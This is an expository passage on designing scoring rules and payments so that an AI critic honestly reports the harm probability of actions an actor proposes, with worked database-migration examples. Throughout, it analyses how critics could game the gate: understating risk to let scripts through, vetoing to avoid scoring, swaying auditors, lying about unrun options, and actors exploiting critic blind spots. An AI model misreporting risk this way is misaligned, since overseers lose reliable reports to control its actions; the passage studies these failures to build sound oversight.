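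The predictor proposed in 2026 by Bengio and colleagues would separate claims from facts in its training data. A reviewer's verdict would be recorded as "the reviewer wrote that the migration was harmless", which is true whether or not the reviewer was right. The statement "the migration was harmless" would be a separate, unobserved variable. The predictor would have to estimate its probability because the statement's truth helps explain the logs and what reviewers and later users wrote. A gate would then query the probability that the migration was harmless instead of relying on the reviewer's verdict.

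The scoring rule can test the probability of an unobserved variable only by how well it helps predict things that do appear in the data, because there is no recorded outcome to compare it with. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect factual variables to dominate the explanations, since one fact can account for many separate statements. They present this as a premise that needs empirical testing, and they specify requirements, but not a finished algorithm, for the step that sorts claims from facts. They also accept that eliciting latent knowledge remains partly unsolved, because a network might have internal beliefs that it cannot express as statements.

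A label can also be accurate but too coarse. Suppose a minor harm is a loss of 2, a major harm is a loss of 500, and a harmless run is a gain of 1. A migration has a 5% chance of minor harm and a 0.3% chance of major harm. Its expected loss is 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6 against an expected benefit of 0.947, so the gate should block it. With a single yes-or-no label, the honest report is 0.053, and a gate with a threshold of 0.1 would let the migration run. The designer could ask for a separate probability for each level of severity and score each one. The designer could also ask for the expected amount of damage and score it by squared error, which is lowest on average when the report equals the mean, but a few disasters would then dominate the training loss.

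### What the critic has to know

Even with a perfect label, the critic might know less than the actor. Suppose 100 migrations look identical in their scripts. Ninety of them have a 2% risk, and ten conflict with recent changes to the live database and have a 50% risk. Only the actor has seen the live database. The critic's honest report for each migration is the average risk, 0.068, so with B = 1 and L = 9 the gate lets all 100 run. On average 6.8 do harm, and the designer's total value is 93.2 - 61.2 = 32. A critic that could see the database would report 0.5 for the ten conflicting migrations. The gate would block them, and the total value would rise to 72.

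The uninformed critic's reports look just like those of a critic that conceals what it knows by reporting an average. But the uninformed critic lacks that knowledge, and changing the scoring rule alone would not give it access to the database.

Lovén and colleagues rule this problem out with an *informed-critic assumption*. The critic observes the true probability for the action the actor selected, or a summary with the same information, while the designer does not. They also state that if the critic sees this probability with noise of size s, the share of actions that the gate wrongly allows grows in proportion to s, provided that some actions have risks near the threshold. The accuracy score worsens only in proportion to s².

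To see why, suppose the report is off by a random amount, with every value between -s and s equally likely. Suppose also that near the threshold, each 0.01-wide band of risk contains 1% of all actions. An action is wrongly allowed only if its risk is less than s above the threshold and the error is negative enough to push its report below the threshold. These actions make up s/4 of all actions. The extra Brier loss is the average squared error, s²/3.

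| Noise s | Actions wrongly let through | Extra Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 2.0% | 0.0021 |
| 0.04 | 1.0% | 0.0005 |
| 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.0001 |

The designer has to cut the extra Brier loss by a factor of a hundred to cut the wrongly permitted actions by a factor of ten. A critic with an excellent score can therefore permit a noticeable number of actions it should have vetoed, and Lovén and colleagues conclude that the set of vetoed actions has to be robust to critic error.

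How much this matters depends on the loss from a wrong permission. In their model of the designer's payoff, each wrongly approved action causes the same loss, however close its risk is to the threshold, so the total loss grows in proportion to s. With the B and L used here, approving an action just above the threshold is only slightly worse than blocking it. Wrongly approved actions exceed the threshold by s/3 on average, so the designer's loss from them shrinks in proportion to s². It is about 0.005 per action at s = 0.08 and about 0.0013 at s = 0.04. The fixed loss is the better model if the threshold is a legal limit, or if the designer has set it high enough that actions just above it are already disastrous.

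### When the actor searches for the critic's mistakes

The noise calculation assumes that the critic's errors are unrelated to the actor's objective. An actor that generates many proposals and submits the best one can break this assumption without intent to deceive.

Suppose 95% of the scripts the actor can write are ordinary, with a 1% risk. The other 5% take a shortcut that skips a consistency check, and they have a 50% risk. The critic can't tell the two kinds apart, so its honest report for every script is 0.0345, well below a threshold of 0.1. If the actor submits the first script it writes, the report is correct on average. Now suppose the actor writes n scripts and submits the fastest, and that a shortcut always makes a script faster.

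| Scripts written | Chance that the submitted script has the shortcut | Actual risk | Honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.035 | 0.0345 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.121 | 0.0345 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.324 | 0.0345 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.497 | 0.0345 |

With twenty scripts, the actual risk is more than nine times the reported risk. The critic's belief is still reasonable for scripts in general, but the scripts the actor submits are no longer typical.

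Searching does not always have this effect. If the actor picked among the scripts at random, the report would still match the risk. It would also match if the actor chose the lowest report from a critic whose reports were correct on average at every value. The report stops matching the risk when the actor selects for something correlated with hidden risk, in this case speed. Lovén and colleagues make a related assumption about agents that report on themselves. They assume that answers a reward model scores higher tend to have larger errors in their stated confidence. They consider this likely when the reward model rewards confident-sounding text, and say it may fail when the reward model penalises overconfidence. They test this kind of selection in an experiment that picks the best of several answers.

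If the critic knows that the submitted script is the fastest of twenty, it can allow for that selection and should report 0.324. Training the critic on the scripts that the actor submits leads to the same number, as long as the actor's behaviour doesn't change. The gate then blocks every script that looks like this, including the ordinary ones, until the critic learns to recognise the shortcut. Meanwhile, an actor still in training may switch to another feature that the critic has missed.

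In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues leave open the problem of how to keep an agent from learning to exploit the estimator's errors. In the 2026 paper, they argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. That argument concerns goals hidden in the predictor itself, and they exclude adversarial queries from it.

### Paying the critic to find out more

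A critic could learn more by running tests, such as trying the migration on a copy of the live database. Strictly proper scores give it some reason to do so, because a better-informed honest report gets a better score on average. In the example with ninety safe migrations and ten conflicting ones, the uninformed critic has an expected Brier loss of 0.068 × 0.932, or about 0.063. A test that distinguishes the two kinds of migration lowers this to about 0.043.

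The critic gains 0.021 per migration, while the designer gains 0.4, because the total value rises from 32 to 72 per hundred migrations. If the test costs 0.1 and the critic has to pay for it, perhaps through a charge on computing time, the critic will skip a test that the designer would want. Multiplying the score by 20 raises the critic's gain to 0.41, which is enough to make the test worth running in this case.

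But the Brier score also rewards information that doesn't change the gate's decision. Suppose a migration is equally likely to have a 50% risk or a 90% risk. A test that reveals the actual risk would reduce the expected Brier loss by 0.04, nearly twice as much as the test on the live database, yet the gate blocks the migration either way. Putting extra weight on thresholds near t reduces this waste, because the score then rewards tests mainly for moving reports across those thresholds.

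Economists have worked out which scores best motivate a reporter to put effort into investigating. Lovén and Tarkoma summarise a result by Li and others that the best score puts all its weight on one threshold, set at the reporter's probability before investigating. A reporter that does no work is then indifferent between the two sides of the threshold, so its initial knowledge earns it as little as possible. Later work by Hartline and others covers several kinds of effort at once, and Neyman and others characterise scores that reward precision. Wu studies the quadratic score as an approximation for a designer who does not know the reporter's initial belief.

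A single-threshold score has the same weakness as the spike described earlier, since it does not penalise misreports that stay on the same side of the threshold as the honest report. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that such a score is the best choice only when the designer has no other instrument. It lacks the curvature that penalises misreporting by an agent that benefits from approval.

### Gating on a cautious estimate

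Some uncertainty will remain even after we run every practical test. An honest report averages over that uncertainty, which can hide a serious possibility. Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose basing the veto on the highest harm probability that any sufficiently plausible theory gives. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can overrule that person, but the most pessimistic member's estimate is never lower than the correct one.

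A *theory* is a complete account of how the data arise, including the probability of harm for each action. The method ranks theories by their plausibility given the data. It keeps a theory if its plausibility is at least α times the combined plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it. The gate then uses the highest harm probability among the kept theories.

Suppose there are three theories about a migration.

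| Plausibility | Harm probability |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 |

The average harm probability is 0.061, so an honest report passes a gate at 0.1. With α = 0.1, the method drops the least plausible theory, because its plausibility of 0.05 is less than a tenth of the total. The highest remaining estimate is 0.12, so the gate blocks the migration. With α = 0.2, only the most plausible theory remains, and the highest estimate falls to 0.01. With α = 0.04, all three theories remain, and it rises to 0.7.

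The paper proves a guarantee for this rule, given an acceptable failure probability δ. If the true theory is among the candidates and α is smaller than δ times that theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 - δ the cautious estimate never falls below the true harm probability, for any action at any time. But α may need to be tiny. With 1,024 theories that are equally plausible at the start and δ = 0.05, it has to be below about 0.00005.

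The cautious estimate also offers some protection against a faulty record. If α is small enough, the theory that the label tracks real harm and the theory that it tracks recorded harm will probably both remain under consideration until the recording first fails. The gate can then block the first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering is harmful under the real-harm theory.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated game with 1,024 possible reward patterns. At each step, an agent chose one of ten options, received a reward, and learned which options gave the highest rewards. If a reward exceeded a limit, the game "exploded" and ended, so seeking reward conflicted directly with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 games for each guardrail.

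The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, and the agent rarely died but earned little; as α approached 1, it rejected few actions and deaths were frequent. At values in between, its results were similar to those of a gate on the average harm probability, sometimes with lower reward and more deaths. When α was large, the cautious rule usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions. Its frequent overestimates were mostly for the less dangerous ones. In this game, the rule made the agent clearly safer only when α was so low that the agent could do little.

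Even a guardrail with access to the true probabilities had a high death rate at a threshold of 0.1. An agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of dying. The formula for t accounts for this only if L includes everything the designer would lose after the harm. If a harm ends the project, L has to include the value of all the later work.

A designer can't get the cautious estimate by asking a critic for it and scoring the answer against the harm label. In the three-theory example, a critic under the Brier score does best by reporting the average, 0.061. The designer would need a separate estimate for each theory, perhaps from several critics that each represent one, and the gate would have to use the highest. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues instead uses one honest probability and sets the guardrail conservatively to allow for approximation error. Its safety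 guarantee does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

The 2024 paper lists excessive caution as an open problem, since even a large dataset may be consistent with a simple theory that treats a harmless action as harmful. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could provide evidence against such theories by demonstrating safe behaviour. Without a mentor, a mistaken theory can persist indefinitely, because the gate keeps blocking the action whose outcome would refute it.

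## When a veto hides the outcome or a report changes it

The arguments for honest reporting so far depend on every report getting a label. But when the gate blocks the migration, the script never runs, so nobody finds out whether it would have damaged the data.

The 2026 role-separation result of Lovén and colleagues does not close this gap. They write the critic's training objective as -(r - h)², the negative squared distance between the report and the true probability of harm, and they drop vetoed actions without running them. In practice, the critic has to be trained on outcomes, because the true probabilities are unknown. This makes no difference if every action runs, because the same report is best under the Brier score computed from outcomes. But if vetoed actions don't run, they have no outcomes to score, and the designer has to decide what score a veto receives.

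Lovén and colleagues' other remedy passes blocked tasks to a trusted delegate, who carries them out. This would produce an outcome, but not a very useful one. If an engineer runs the same script by hand, the veto hasn't prevented any harm. If the engineer repairs the script first, the label describes the repaired script rather than the blocked one.

### What a veto should earn

Suppose the designer gives every veto a score of 0 and every action that runs its ordinary Brier score. A critic with h = 0.05 that reports honestly lets the migration run and expects a score of -0.0475. If it reports 0.15 instead, the gate blocks the migration and the critic gets 0. The critic therefore does best by blocking every action whose outcome is uncertain, which avoids the Brier score just as staying silent does when silence scores 0.

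The designer might then add 1 to the score of every action that runs. Now a critic with h = 0.2 gets 0 for an honest report, because the gate blocks the migration. If it reports 0.1 instead, the migration runs and the critic scores 1 - 0.17 = 0.83 on average. Even a critic that is certain of harm scores 0.19 by reporting 0.1.

The right bonus lies in between. It should make a critic whose belief is exactly t indifferent between running and blocking, so it should equal the critic's expected Brier loss from an honest report, t(1 - t). With t = 0.1, the bonus is 0.09.

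| Bonus when the action runs | h = 0.05, honest report (runs) | h = 0.2, report of 0.1 (runs) | Any veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.0475 | -0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9525 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 0.0425 | -0.08 | 0 |

With the bonus of 0.09, the critic gains by letting the 5% risk through and by blocking the 20% risk. Among reports that let an action run, the honest one has the highest expected score, so the designer also gets the critic's exact risk estimates below the threshold. The method works for any threshold up to 0.5, but the designer has to adjust the bonus when the threshold changes. If the designer lowers the threshold to 0.05 and leaves the bonus at 0.09, a critic with h = 0.07 gains by reporting 0.05.

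Above the threshold, every report earns 0, so the critic has no reason to report 0.2 instead of 0.9. The veto is correct either way, but the exact number matters if the designer wants to send borderline vetoes to a human reviewer or raise the threshold later.

A designer could instead leave vetoed actions out of the training data and fit the critic to the rest. If training only compares reports with labels in a fixed log, it doesn't reward the critic for vetoing. But it also doesn't correct reports that wrongly block a type of script. If the critic reports 0.15 for a type whose real risk is 0.02, the gate blocks all of those scripts, so there are no labels to show that the report is too high. Training can correct the opposite mistake, because scripts reported at 0.02 with a real risk of 0.15 do run, and their harms show up in the data.

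### Running some vetoed actions anyway

Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues found a way to restore honest incentives for predictions that guide a choice. The decision maker gives every action some chance of being taken, and divides the score by that chance. Applied to the gate, an action with a report above t still runs with a small probability e. If it runs, the critic's score is S(r, y)/e. If it doesn't, the score is 0. The expected score is

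e × (1/e) × [h·S(r, 1) + (1 - h)·S(r, 0)],

and e cancels. The critic faces the same expected score as if every action ran, so the honest report is the unique best one on both sides of the threshold. The trials also supply the labels that correct an overcautious critic.

With e = 0.01, the designer runs one in a hundred vetoed migrations. Running a migration with h = 0.2 loses 1 on average, so the trials lose an average of 0.01 per veto. The loss is much larger when harms are very bad. If L = 999 and an action has a 50% chance of harm, running it loses 499 on average, so running it 1% of the time loses about 5 per veto, which is five times the benefit of a harmless action.

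With a smaller e, fewer vetoed actions run, but the score is noisier. At e = 0.01, the critic's score for an honest report of 0.2 is 0 in 99 cases out of 100, and otherwise -4 or -64. The score's standard deviation is 2.88, compared with 0.24 when every action runs, so the designer needs 144 times as many actions to estimate the average equally well. The designer can vary e with the report, for example 5% just above the threshold and 0.1% for reports above 0.5, as long as e is never zero and each score uses the weight that matches its e.

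*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) raises several objections to this scheme. People often can't commit to a sufficiently bad action, even with a small probability, and they may not know the exact probabilities with which they act. In machine learning, arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data. An e of 10⁻⁴⁰ would satisfy the theorem, but no trial would happen, and the network would learn as if vetoes scored 0.

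Small errors in e matter too. Suppose the designer sets e to 0.01, but engineers quietly cancel half of the trials. The real probability is then 0.005, but the weight is still 100, so the expected loss after a veto is half what it should be. A critic with h = 0.05 expects to lose 0.0475 by reporting honestly and about 0.025 by reporting just above 0.1, so it will block a migration that should run.

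### A substitute for the missing label

A safer option is to test vetoed scripts on a copy of the database and use the result as the label. But if the designer uses the copy only for vetoed scripts, the critic can gain by vetoing a good script, because the outcome on the copy is easier to predict. Suppose an otherwise harmless script has a 5% chance of conflicting with live traffic, which the copy doesn't have. An honest report of 0.05 lets the script run on the live database, and the critic's expected loss is 0.0475. A report just above 0.1 sends the script to the copy, where it is certain to do no harm, and the loss is about 0.01.

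The designer can remove this incentive by running every script on the copy, including those the gate vetoes, and scoring all reports against that result. The critic then reports honestly about the copy. For permitted scripts, the designer has both results and can measure how often a script that passed on the copy did harm on the live system. For vetoed scripts, the designer has to assume that this rate would be the same.

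Human auditors can also judge what a blocked script would have done, but the critic's own report can sway them. An auditor who sees a report of 0.9 may suspect the script and mark it harmful. *Beyond Self-Resolution* calls this *leakage* and measures it by how far an adviser's report can shift the probabilities of the label that decides the adviser's pay. It proves that leakage ε reduces the advantage of honesty by at most 2sε, where s is the most the payment can change when the label changes. Half of this bound comes from manipulating the label and half from pandering to an auditor who is already biased.

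Under the Brier score, s is at most 1. A critic with h = 0.2 loses 0.0225 by reporting 0.05. If its report can shift the auditor's verdict by 5 percentage points, that loss could shrink by as much as 0.1, and the theorem no longer guarantees honesty. At 1 percentage point, the reduction is at most 0.02, so honest reporting still scores better, though narrowly. Multiplying the score doesn't help, because it multiplies the reduction too.

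Auditors should therefore not see the report. They should also receive some permitted scripts, or they would know that every script in their queue had a report above the threshold. The paper also suggests taking a random share of labels from a source that the report can't affect, which reduces leakage in proportion. If 80% of labels come from such a source, leakage of 0.05 falls to 0.01. According to the paper, testing the auditors from outside can't show that leakage is small when labels are complex. It recommends limiting leakage by design, for instance through differential privacy, which bounds how much any one input can affect an output.

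### Giving the critic a share in the outcome

A simple payment is enough if the designer needs only the right veto. The critic gets t - y when the action runs and 0 when the gate blocks it. With t = 0.1, it gains 0.1 from a harmless run and loses 0.9 from a harmful one. Its expected payment from a run is t - h, which is positive exactly when h is below the threshold t. The critic's expected payment is therefore higher from a run at h = 0.05 and from a veto at h = 0.2.

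This payment gives the critic a fixed share of the designer's gain or loss. Since t = B/(B + L), multiplying t - y by B + L gives the designer's payoff, which is B for a harmless run and -L for a harmful one. But the payment doesn't depend on r once the gate has decided, so a critic with h = 0.05 expects the same payment whether it reports 0.01 or 0.09.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out how much more a designer can learn in this way. In their setting, an expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The principal follows the recommendation, observes the outcome and pays the expert. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payments make the expert recommend the best action and predict honestly.

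They show that an ordinary proper score fails because it rewards recommending predictable actions. In their example, the best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, while another action always leads to the same bad outcome. With an honest prediction, their version of the Brier score gives the expert 1/m for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert will recommend the bad one.

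A payment that avoids this problem must be a non-negative share in the principal's utility, plus or minus an amount that depends on the report. The principal can offer shares at a range of prices. An expert who thinks a share is worth 0.7 buys every share priced below 0.7, and the number bought reveals the expected utility of the recommended action. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from edge cases, expected utility is the only feature of the outcome that such a payment can strictly elicit. Any reward for being right about other features, such as the variance, would distort the recommendation.

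The Brier score with a bonus of t(1 - t) fits this description. A critic whose report r lets the action through earns 1 - 2r more if the action is harmless than if it does harm. It therefore holds 1 - 2r shares in harmlessness, and a lower report gives it more. The number of shares would be negative for reports above 0.5, which is why the bonus fails for thresholds above 0.5.

For a yes-or-no label, the restriction to expected utility loses no information when an action runs. The value of running it is (1 - h)B - hL, so the designer can calculate h from it. With several levels of harm, the designer would learn the expected damage but not the separate chances of minor and major harm. If the critic recommends a veto, the designer learns only the value of doing nothing, which contains no information about the script.

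These payments require the designer to put a value on the outcome. Hudson points out that this is often difficult and can fail when the outcome changes the principal's values or ability to report them honestly. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their analysis to several experts and conclude that none should be able to sell shares short, since short sellers profit when the project goes badly. A critic with a short position would gain if the gate let a harmful script through.

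### Drawing the threshold at random

A random threshold makes the payment t - y depend on the exact report. After the critic reports r, the designer draws a number c uniformly between 0 and 1. If r is at most c, the action runs and the critic gets c - y. Otherwise the gate blocks the action and the critic gets 0, so the designer never needs a label for a blocked action.

A critic with belief h expects c - h from a run at threshold c. The action runs at every c from r to 1, so the critic's expected payment is

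∫ (c - h) dc from r to 1 = (1 - r²)/2 - h(1 - r).

The slope of this expression as r changes is h - r. It is positive when r is below h and negative when r is above h, so the payment peaks at r = h and nowhere else. Rearranging gives

(1 - h)²/2 - (r - h)²/2,

which shows that a misreport costs exactly half as much as under the Brier score. A proper score is a sum of losses over all possible gates, and here the designer picks one of those gates at random and uses it.

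A misreport matters only when the threshold c falls between the critic's belief h and its report r. A critic that believes 0.2 but reports 0.3 misses an expected gain of 0.05 if c is 0.25. If it reports 0.1 instead and c is 0.15, it expects to lose 0.05. Economists use the same idea in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, in which a person names a price for an object and a random draw determines whether the sale goes through.

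The random threshold keeps the critic honest, but it also lets through many actions that should be vetoed. A script with h = 0.2 runs 80% of the time, which loses the designer 0.8 on average, and even a script with h = 0.9 runs one time in ten. The designer can reduce the damage by using the fixed threshold of 0.1 for 99% of actions and a random one for the other 1%, provided the critic doesn't know which applies when it reports. The critic is then rewarded for the right veto under the fixed threshold and for the exact probability under the random one, so the honest report is still its only best report. The script with h = 0.2 now runs only 0.8% of the time. But a critic that reports 0.3 instead of 0.2 loses just 0.00005 on average, and scaling up the rare payments to strengthen the incentive would make them as noisy as the inverse-probability weights.

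Another option is to draw c from a narrow range, such as 0.05 to 0.15. No script with a report above 0.15 would run. The critic would have a strict incentive to report its belief exactly only when that belief is within the range, but those are the cases where a small error changes the gate's decision.

### When a warning changes the risk

All these repairs treat h as fixed while the critic chooses r. But the actor may read the report and revise its plan. Researchers call a prediction *performative* if making it affects the outcome.

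Suppose every migration runs, with no gate to block it, but the actor sees the harm report first and adds backups and checks in proportion to the warning. A report of r then makes the actual risk 0.25(1 - r). An honest report must match the risk that results from making it. Here that report is 0.2, since 0.25 × (1 - 0.2) = 0.2. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a report a *fixed point* and uses it as the standard of honesty.

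The honest report has an expected Brier loss of 0.16. If the critic reports 0.25 instead, the actor takes more care and the risk falls to 0.1875. A safer migration is easier to predict, so the expected loss falls to 0.156, and the critic exaggerates to get this lower loss.

A higher report can also raise the probability of recorded harm. Suppose monitoring staff look less closely at migrations with low harm reports, so that the probability of *recorded* harm is 0.16 + 0.2r. The fixed point is again 0.2, but the best report is 0.1, which makes the probability of recorded harm 0.18 and the expected loss 0.154. A report of 0.1 would pass a gate at t = 0.1.

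Both results follow from one formula. Write f(r) for the probability of harm after a report of r, and f'(r) for its slope. The expected Brier loss is f(r)(1 - r)² + (1 - f(r))r². Setting its slope to zero gives

r - f(r) = f'(r)(r - 1/2).

For risks below one half, the critic understates harm if the label moves in the same direction as the report, and overstates it if the label moves in the opposite direction. The size of the error is the slope times the report's distance from 0.5, which is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 in the monitoring example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same expression is an upper bound on the error for the Brier score, in a form that covers any number of outcomes.

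They also prove that the best-scoring report is usually dishonest. For any strictly proper score, another report can score better than the fixed point, even when the fixed point is unique. If the function f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, the best report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random functions, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.1.

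Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, tries to repair the score with audits. The expert pays a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the report and the original probability. In the monitoring example, a penalty of five times that squared distance raises the best report from 0.1 to about 0.19. No finite penalty raises it all the way to 0.2 while the proper score remains in place, so Chan replaces the score with a constant payment and relies on the audit penalty alone. But the audit requires already knowing how far the report was from the original probability, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

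For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the right score can bring the best report as close to honesty as the designer likes, if the slope of f has a known limit. The error for a general score is f'(r)G'(r)/G''(r), where G is the convex function that generates the score. With G'(r) = -e^(-kr), the size of the error is the slope divided by k. If the slope is 0.2 and the designer wants an error of at most 0.01, k has to be at least 20. With k = 20, the same small misreport lowers the expected score about seven times as much near 0.05 as near 0.15. For an error of at most 0.001, k has to be at least 200, and the ratio rises to nearly 500 million. A network trained on that score would learn almost nothing about the higher risks. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance.

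With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given slope. This limit applies when a designer asks for the probabilities of no harm, minor harm and major harm in a single report.

An honest report can still lead to a bad outcome if there are several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers act on the prediction, and the resulting probability of a run matches the prediction at 10%, 60% and 90%. Honest reports of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer 10%, which makes a run much less likely.

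Training can avoid rewarding the critic for influencing outcomes if it holds the outcomes fixed while it adjusts the reports. The designer can do this by repeatedly collecting outcomes under the current critic and retraining it on them. In the example with backups, a critic that starts by reporting 0.25 moves to 0.1875, then 0.203, then 0.199, and settles at 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated gradient descent of this kind leads to fixed points under suitable conditions.

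The fixed log is only a partial safeguard. Hudson lists four ways a predictor could come to use its influence without being trained to. It might search over possible reports for the one with the best expected score. Selection among many models could favour manipulative ones. A model trained on historical data might behave differently once it can affect outcomes. Or developers might build it by some method other than gradient updates.

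### Choosing among several proposals

The designer can prevent the critic from influencing the outcome through revisions by asking how likely harm is if this exact script runs. Any change to the script then counts as a new proposal and needs a new report. But such conditional questions give the critic another kind of influence, because its answers determine which script runs.

In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that this is a general problem. Suppose one expert predicts the outcome of every available action, and the principal always takes the action with the best prediction. Then no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee both that the expert predicts honestly for the best action and that the principal chooses it. A rule is symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike, as the Brier and logarithmic scores do.

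Their example, as Hudson retells it, can be applied to a failing database with two rescue scripts. Script A has a 50% chance of losing data and script B a 75% chance. The designer will run the script with the lower harm report, and the critic gets a logarithmic score for that script only. If the critic is honest, A runs and the expected score is -0.693. If it reports 0.8 for A and an honest 0.75 for B, B runs and the expected score rises to -0.562. The critic lied only about A, which never runs, so no outcome can expose the lie.

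This conflict disappears when all the risks are below one half and the designer wants only the least harmful script, because the safest script is then also the most predictable. It returns when scripts differ in usefulness. Suppose one migration has a 5% risk and would speed up every query, while another has a 0.5% risk and only renames an unused column. The designer prefers the faster queries. The critic expects a Brier loss of 0.0475 on the useful migration and 0.005 on the trivial one, so it gains by reporting a risk above the threshold for the useful one.

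The theorem allows asymmetric scores. If the designer adds one point to the Brier score whenever no harm occurs, an honest critic expects a score of (1 - h)². That is 0.25 for script A and 0.0625 for script B, so the critic now wants A to run. Hudson requires symmetry so that the designer does not have to rank all possible outcomes, which is a notoriously difficult part of aligning AI systems. A designer with a harm label has already done part of that ranking. The extra point leads the critic to prefer the right rescue script, but the critic would still favour renaming the column over speeding up the queries. To change that preference, the critic's share has to cover benefits as well as harms, as in Oesterheld and Conitzer's payments.

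### Testing for influence with a causal diagram

A designer may not know whether a training set-up rewards the critic for its influence. Kenton and colleagues, who warned that a diagram can wrongly show a critic as a mere predictor, propose drawing the diagram from experiments. They count a system as an agent if it would learn to behave differently when its actions had different effects.

Their diagrams contain ordinary variables, such as the harm report, the veto and the label. Each has a *mechanism* variable that describes how its value is determined, such as the critic's reporting rule or the gate's threshold. The experimenter changes one mechanism, lets the system relearn, and checks whether another mechanism changes in response. In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left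 instead and the mouse learns to go left, the diagram gets an arrow from the mechanism that places the cheese to the mouse's decision rule.

The designer can run the same test on the gate by training one critic with t = 0.1 and another with t = 0.3, on the same scripts with the same risks. If every action gets a label and an ordinary Brier score, the two critics should give the same reports. If vetoes score 0, a critic with h = 0.05 will learn to report above 0.1 in the first case and above 0.3 in the second. This difference shows that training rewards the critic for what the gate does with its report. To test for influence through the actor, the designer could compare an actor that responds to warnings with one that ignores them, and set the risks so that the honest report is 0.2 in both cases.

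The designer has to retrain the critic for each test, because a finished network with frozen weights will give the same reports whatever happens to the gate. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as the agent in most reinforcement learning, rather than the policy it produces. They compare the policy to a thermostat, which doesn't adapt when someone turns the heater into a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known.

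### Scoring two critics against each other

Hudson gets around Othman and Sandholm's theorem by adding a second predictor. Each predictor's score is its own proper score minus the other's, so the two scores always add up to zero. The principal is *optimistic*, meaning that if the predictors disagree about an action, the principal believes the more favorable prediction.

In the rescue example, suppose one critic reports 0.8 for script A and the other reports an honest 0.5. Both report 0.75 for script B. The optimistic designer runs A. Under the Brier score, the dishonest critic's expected loss is 0.34 and the honest critic's is 0.25, so their expected scores are -0.09 and +0.09. If both critics report 0.8, B runs and both score zero, but either could gain 0.09 by switching to the honest report. Neither critic benefits from steering the designer towards a predictable script, because this raises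 both proper scores equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

Hudson proves that with at least two predictors, the designer's preferred action is taken in every equilibrium, and all predictors report honestly about it. In an equilibrium, no predictor can raise its score by changing only its own report. Hudson also proves that a symmetric score can achieve this only if it is zero-sum, and concludes that such incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident. If the actor offers many proposals, the designer can search them by repeatedly splitting the list in half and asking the critics to compare the halves. This takes about ten comparisons for a thousand proposals.

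The method also suits a gate with a single proposal. Suppose the gate runs a script if either critic reports 0.1 or less. If the script runs, each critic gets the difference between the two Brier scores, and if the gate blocks it, both get 0. Two honest critics expect 0 either way, so neither gains by blocking the script or letting it run. If h = 0.05 and both report 0.2, either can expect to gain 0.0225 by reporting honestly instead, which lets the script run. If h = 0.2, a critic that reports 0.1 to get the script through expects to lose 0.01 to its honest rival.

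Reports on blocked scripts are less exact, but they can't be wildly wrong. Suppose h = 0.2 and one critic reports 0.9. The other can report 0.1, force the script to run and expect to win by 0.49 - 0.01 = 0.48. The first critic is safe from this only if it reports 0.3 or less, because then its error is no larger than the 0.1 error its rival must make to force the run. To get exact numbers, the designer can add random trials. Hudson shows that with two predictors, the trials can be limited to actions the designer would be willing to risk if the true probabilities were known, so nobody has to promise to run a catastrophic script.

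Optimism is a strange rule for a safety gate because adding a second critic can make a risky script more likely to pass. Suppose a script has a risk of 0.12, and each critic's honest estimate is equally likely to be 0.08 or 0.16, independently of the other. One critic alone would let the script through half the time, while two critics with an optimistic gate would let it through 75% of the time. Averaging the reports would reduce this to 25%, and Hudson proves that averaging can also work with two predictors. But the proof requires that each predictor be able to offset the other's exaggeration, which a gate with a low threshold doesn't allow. If one critic reports 0.5, the average is at least 0.25 whatever the other reports, so the gate blocks the script and the exaggeration is never tested.

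Hudson's theorems also assume that all predictors know the true probabilities. If only one critic has seen the conflict in the live database, the optimistic gate follows the other critic's low report, and the warning has no effect. When critics have different information, one can even score better by lying. Suppose one critic knows that h = 0.45 and its rival mistakenly reports 0.95. An honest report leads to a veto and a score of 0. A report of 0.1 lets the script run and gives the better-informed critic an expected score of 0.25 - 0.1225 = 0.1275.

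Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. The training deliberately rewarded predictors for influencing the choice of action. With an ordinary score, the predictors became very accurate about the actions the principal took, because they steered the principal towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, and so did utility.

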